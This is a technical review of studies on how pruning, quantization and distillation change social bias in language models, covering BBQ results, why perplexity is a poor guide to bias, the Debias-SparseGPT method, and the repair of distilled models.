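*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) compares three pruning methods on three chat models. Random pruning removes weights regardless of what they do. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input on a sample of web text, then removes the weights with the lowest products. Ma and colleagues adapted their score for neurons from Wanda.

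Rath and Maliakkal pruned models to four levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), from 10% to 70%. They asked each model 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. The correct answer is always "unknown", and a model that guesses at random gives the stereotyped answer a third of the time. In the table of results for Wanda, each cell gives perplexity, then the share of stereotyped answers.

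| Model | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9 / 6.5% | 13.1 / 6.5% | 67.7 / 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 / 28.2% | 4.5 / 51.9% | 7.1 / 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 / 14.9% | 5.7 / 14.4% | 19.4 / 38.1% |

The most striking result is for Mistral at 50% sparsity, where perplexity rose by only 3.5% but the share of stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%, to well above chance. At the same sparsity, magnitude pruning gave 41% and random pruning 33%.

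Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda, the pruning method that best preserves language ability, increases bias the most. At 50% sparsity, this is true only of Mistral. Wanda left measured bias almost unchanged in Gemma and Phi, while magnitude pruning raised it in Phi from 15% to about 34%.

Random pruning destroyed the models' language ability. At 30% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity was already above 41,000, and it answered BBQ questions at chance level.

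### How much of the change is guessing

At 70% sparsity, much of the apparent rise in bias comes from models guessing in cases where they used to answer "unknown". Gemma gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time, "unknown" 33.7% and the counter-stereotyped answer 33.1%. BBQ's own bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones. By that score, bias fell from 0.06 to zero in Gemma, from 0.17 to 0.08 in Mistral and from 0.10 to 0.03 in Phi.

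Rath and Maliakkal also took the questions to which a model never gave a stereotyped answer before pruning, and counted how many received at least one in five attempts afterwards. With Wanda at 70% sparsity, the share was 59% for Gemma, 55% for Mistral and 48% for Phi. Guessing could produce figures like these. If each guess had a one-in-three chance of being stereotyped, a model that guessed anew each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of the questions, and one that repeated its first guess would do so for 33%.

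Guessing can't explain Mistral's result at 50% sparsity. Rath and Maliakkal report that "unknown" answers became steadily rarer as sparsity rose, falling to 26.5% at 70% sparsity, so their share at 50% was at least that high. That leaves at most 21.6% for counter-stereotyped answers, which means the BBQ score rose from 0.17 to at least 0.30.

They attribute this to Wanda keeping the weights that matter most for ordinary web text, which rarely requires a model to withhold judgement. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for why Gemma and Phi were unaffected at 50% sparsity.

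### Other models and other forms of compression

The effect also depended on the model in other experiments. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Some prune, while others use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Among models that had not collapsed, the overall preference for stereotyped answers on BBQ changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and it mostly fell.

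A small average change in bias can hide larger changes in opposite directions. When Wu and colleagues removed 15% of Llama's layers, stereotyped preferences on WinoBias rose by about 7 points for men and fell by about 9 for women. Results for single groups are less certain because they come from fewer questions. In one pruned version of Qwen, bias about Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −17 to +74.

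von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, pruned half the weights of two models with Wanda. Accuracy on BBQ fell from 79% to 50% in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 83% to 79% in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's MMLU accuracy also fell by about 21 points, so its lower BBQ accuracy may reflect general damage rather than stronger stereotypes.

Rath and Maliakkal argue that pruning is riskier than quantization, but the risk also depends on the model and the degree of compression. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that when weights were stored in 3 bits, models gave stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the BBQ questions they had previously answered without bias. When half the weights were pruned with Wanda, the figures were 41% for Mistral, 8% for Phi and 1% for Gemma.

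### Why perplexity is a poor guide to bias

Perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, so it changes little when a model loses a skill it rarely needs. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on whether the model can withhold judgement, and pruning halves the probability the model gives to the right token there. The average negative log-probability rises by 0.69 / 1,000, which raises perplexity by 0.07%. That change is too small to notice, even though the model has become much worse at withholding judgement, the skill BBQ tests.

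Perplexity can also rise sharply while bias barely changes. At 50% sparsity, it rose by 47% in Gemma and 28% in Phi, with almost no change in stereotyped answers. Bias also doesn't increase steadily with damage, because a moderately damaged model may stop answering "unknown" but still follow stereotypes, while a badly damaged one answers at random.

Toxicity scores have a similar weakness. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that heavily pruned models write broken English, which automatic classifiers often rate as harmless. Bias on BBQ and UnQover stayed level or rose with every pruning method except magnitude pruning. Further fine-tuning made the models less toxic but did not reduce this bias.

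Tests of knowledge and reasoning are not a reliable substitute for a bias test. Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between retained performance and retained fairness. The correlation was not statistically significant, but 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Debias-SparseGPT

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, added a term about bias to SparseGPT, an ordinary compression method. SparseGPT prunes one weight matrix at a time and adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's outputs on sample texts change as little as possible.

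The new version uses pairs of sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. Let X₀ and X₁ be the layer's inputs for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and let ΔX = X₀ − X₁. The method looks for a pruned matrix Ŵ that minimises

½ (‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖²) + ‖WΔX − ŴΔX‖²

The first two terms preserve the output for each sentence, and the third preserves the difference between them. All three enter the matrix

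H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2 ΔX ΔXᵀ

which the method uses twice. It first scores each weight wₚ by how much removing it would increase the error, and prunes the weights with the lowest scores:

score = wₚ² / (2 (H⁻¹)ₚₚ)

It then corrects the remaining weights to make up for the loss:

Δw = −(wₚ / (H⁻¹)ₚₚ) · H⁻¹eₚ

where eₚ selects the column of H⁻¹ that belongs to the pruned weight.

Suppose a layer's output is 0.1 × A + 0.1 × B. Input A is 5 for both sentences, while B is 7 for the stereotyped sentence and 1 for the other, so the outputs are 1.2 and 0.6. Without the third term, both weights score 0.09. With it, A's weight scores 0.18 and B's scores 0.45, so the method prunes A's weight.

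The correction changes too. If SparseGPT pruned A's weight, it would raise B's to 0.18, and the difference between the two outputs would grow from 0.6 to 1.08. Debias-SparseGPT raises B's weight only to 0.13, so the difference grows only to 0.80.

Pruning B's weight instead would have made the two outputs equal, but the third term also counts that as an error. The method is therefore designed to stop pruning from changing how the model treats the two groups, not to remove a difference that was already there.

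### Results at each level of sparsity

The table compares SparseGPT with Debias-SparseGPT, in that order. The UnQover and BBQ scores show how often the model correctly answered that the text doesn't give the answer. In the 1:4 pattern, one weight in every group of four is zero, and in the 2:4 pattern two are. In the other rows, the zeros follow no fixed pattern.

| Model and sparsity | UnQover (%) | BBQ (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
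|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unpruned | 30.1 | 76.4 | 63.2 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 27.3 / 34.9 | 71.3 / 72.3 | 62.7 / 63.1 | 7.3 / 7.3 |
| 1:4 | 35.6 / 60.5 | 67.1 / 70.7 | 59.1 / 59.8 | 8.2 / 8.2 |
| 50% | 27.4 / 28.6 | 49.7 / 46.2 | 47.7 / 48.3 | 11.3 / 11.3 |
| 2:4 | 31.6 / 31.6 | 43.1 / 44.8 | 27.1 / 24.6 | 29.4 / 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unpruned | 73.2 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 72.4 / 73.4 | 86.8 / 86.6 | 68.5 / 68.4 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
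| 1:4 | 70.6 / 74.4 | 85.4 / 86.6 | 67.4 / 67.7 | 7.9 / 7.9 |
| 50% | 78.4 / 80.4 | 82.5 / 82.5 | 62.2 / 62.6 | 9.6 / 9.7 |
| 2:4 | 28.5 / 24.9 | 64.1 / 66.7 | 50.4 / 48.2 | 15.9 / 16.2 |

The extra term had almost no effect on general ability except at 2:4, where it lowered MMLU accuracy by about another 2 points. Its benefit was usually small. Llama's UnQover score of 60.5% is an exception, but the objective doesn't explain it, because the method tries to imitate the unpruned model, which scored half as much. Removing the same share of weights without a fixed pattern gave only 34.9%. Proskurina and colleagues point out that Llama's answers on this test had low confidence, so a slight shift may have changed many of them.

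The study tested nine models at 1:4. UnQover accuracy was higher than with SparseGPT in all nine, with a median gain of 3 points. BBQ accuracy rose in five and fell in four, although the study reports an improvement in every model. Both tests reward a model for answering "not stated", and the study did not include questions whose answer is in the text, so some models may simply have declined to answer more often.

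Some Nvidia chips can skip the zeros in the 2:4 pattern, which made Qwen run 2.7 times as fast. Rath and Maliakkal, by contrast, found that pruning without a pattern saved neither time nor storage on an Apple computer. Qwen's poor scores at 2:4 came partly from the sample texts, which were all short sentence pairs from StereoSet. Adding 256 ordinary conversations raised UnQover accuracy to 42.5% with SparseGPT and 47.3% with Debias-SparseGPT, and MMLU accuracy to about 54% with both. Adding the conversations therefore helped more than the debiasing term did.

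Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether debiasing transfers between kinds of social bias in this setting. They got 53% on UnQover's questions about race when they used only the sentence pairs about religion, compared with 39% when they used only the pairs about race. The debiasing did not depend on using pairs from the same category as the questions. But they did not run SparseGPT on the same subsets, so the religion sentences may just have been better sample texts.

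### What a smaller student inherits

Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, ran an early systematic test of whether students inherit social bias. They fine-tuned three BERT teachers on MNLI and distilled them into students with 1 to 12 layers. In one bias test, the models had to judge whether "physician bought a car" implies "woman bought a car". The right answer is "neutral", since the first sentence does not give the physician's gender. Other tests compared the models' vectors for words and sentences about gender, race, age and illness.

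The students' scores were broadly similar to their teachers'. Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased, and in most tests bias peaked at 4 layers. Smaller students were mostly less biased but much less accurate. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that models with little capacity rely more on biases in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because even students with all 12 layers, which were about as accurate as their teachers, were often more biased.

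The bias scores also varied widely between the three teachers, which differed only in their random starting points, so small differences between teacher and student mean little. The results contradict Xu and Hu (2022), who found that compression could make models fairer. They also differ from Delobelle and Berendt's, in which ordinary distilled models scored as less stereotyped than their teachers on one measure. For dataset shortcuts, Cheng and colleagues warn that a student may amplify whatever bias remains in a partly debiased teacher.

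Results for newer models vary just as much. Von Rad and colleagues tested two students made by cutting Llama 3.1 8B to half its size and training the smaller model on the original's outputs. Their MMLU accuracy was 61% and 58%, close to the original's 61%, but their BBQ accuracy fell from 79% to 44% and 43%. The students followed instructions at most half as well as the original, which could account for some of the drop. A student of Qwen2.5 7B, made with a gentler compression method, kept its teacher's BBQ accuracy of 83% even though its MMLU accuracy fell by 7 points.

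### Repairing a distilled model

A developer who finds a fault in a distilled model often can't repeat the distillation, because the original training texts are not available. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, instead change the student's weights directly, using pairs of good and bad answers. In one pair, fortune cookies come from San Francisco (true) or from China (false). The loss for a pair is

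L = −log P(good) − α · log σ(log(odds of good / odds of bad))

where the odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), σ is the logistic function, and α sets the weight of the comparison. The repaired weights are

θ' = θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L

The matrix G measures how strongly each change in the weights would affect the model's predictions on ordinary text, β sets the size of the step, and λ keeps the inverse stable. Suppose L falls equally fast in two directions, λ is 0.1, and G is 0.1 in one direction and 9.9 in the other. The step is then 50 times as long in the first direction, where changing the weights disturbs the model's other predictions less. Shubham and colleagues estimated G from substitute texts, so they did not need the original texts.

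The six repaired students had 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Their scores improved by 5.3–8.6% for ethics and 1.6–6.1% for truthfulness, and their perplexity was at most 1.6% worse. The ethics and truthfulness percentages are relative changes in a log-odds score, so they depend on the starting score and do not show how many more answers were right. In the largest GPT-2 student, for example, both scores improved by 0.30, which is 8.6% for ethics but 4.8% for truthfulness.

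The comparison also leaves out the teachers and ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs, so it can't show whether the repair restored what distillation had lost or whether G kept perplexity stable. Shubham and colleagues did not measure social bias. The same loss could be used with pairs of stereotyped and unstereotyped answers, but testing this would require measuring bias directly.
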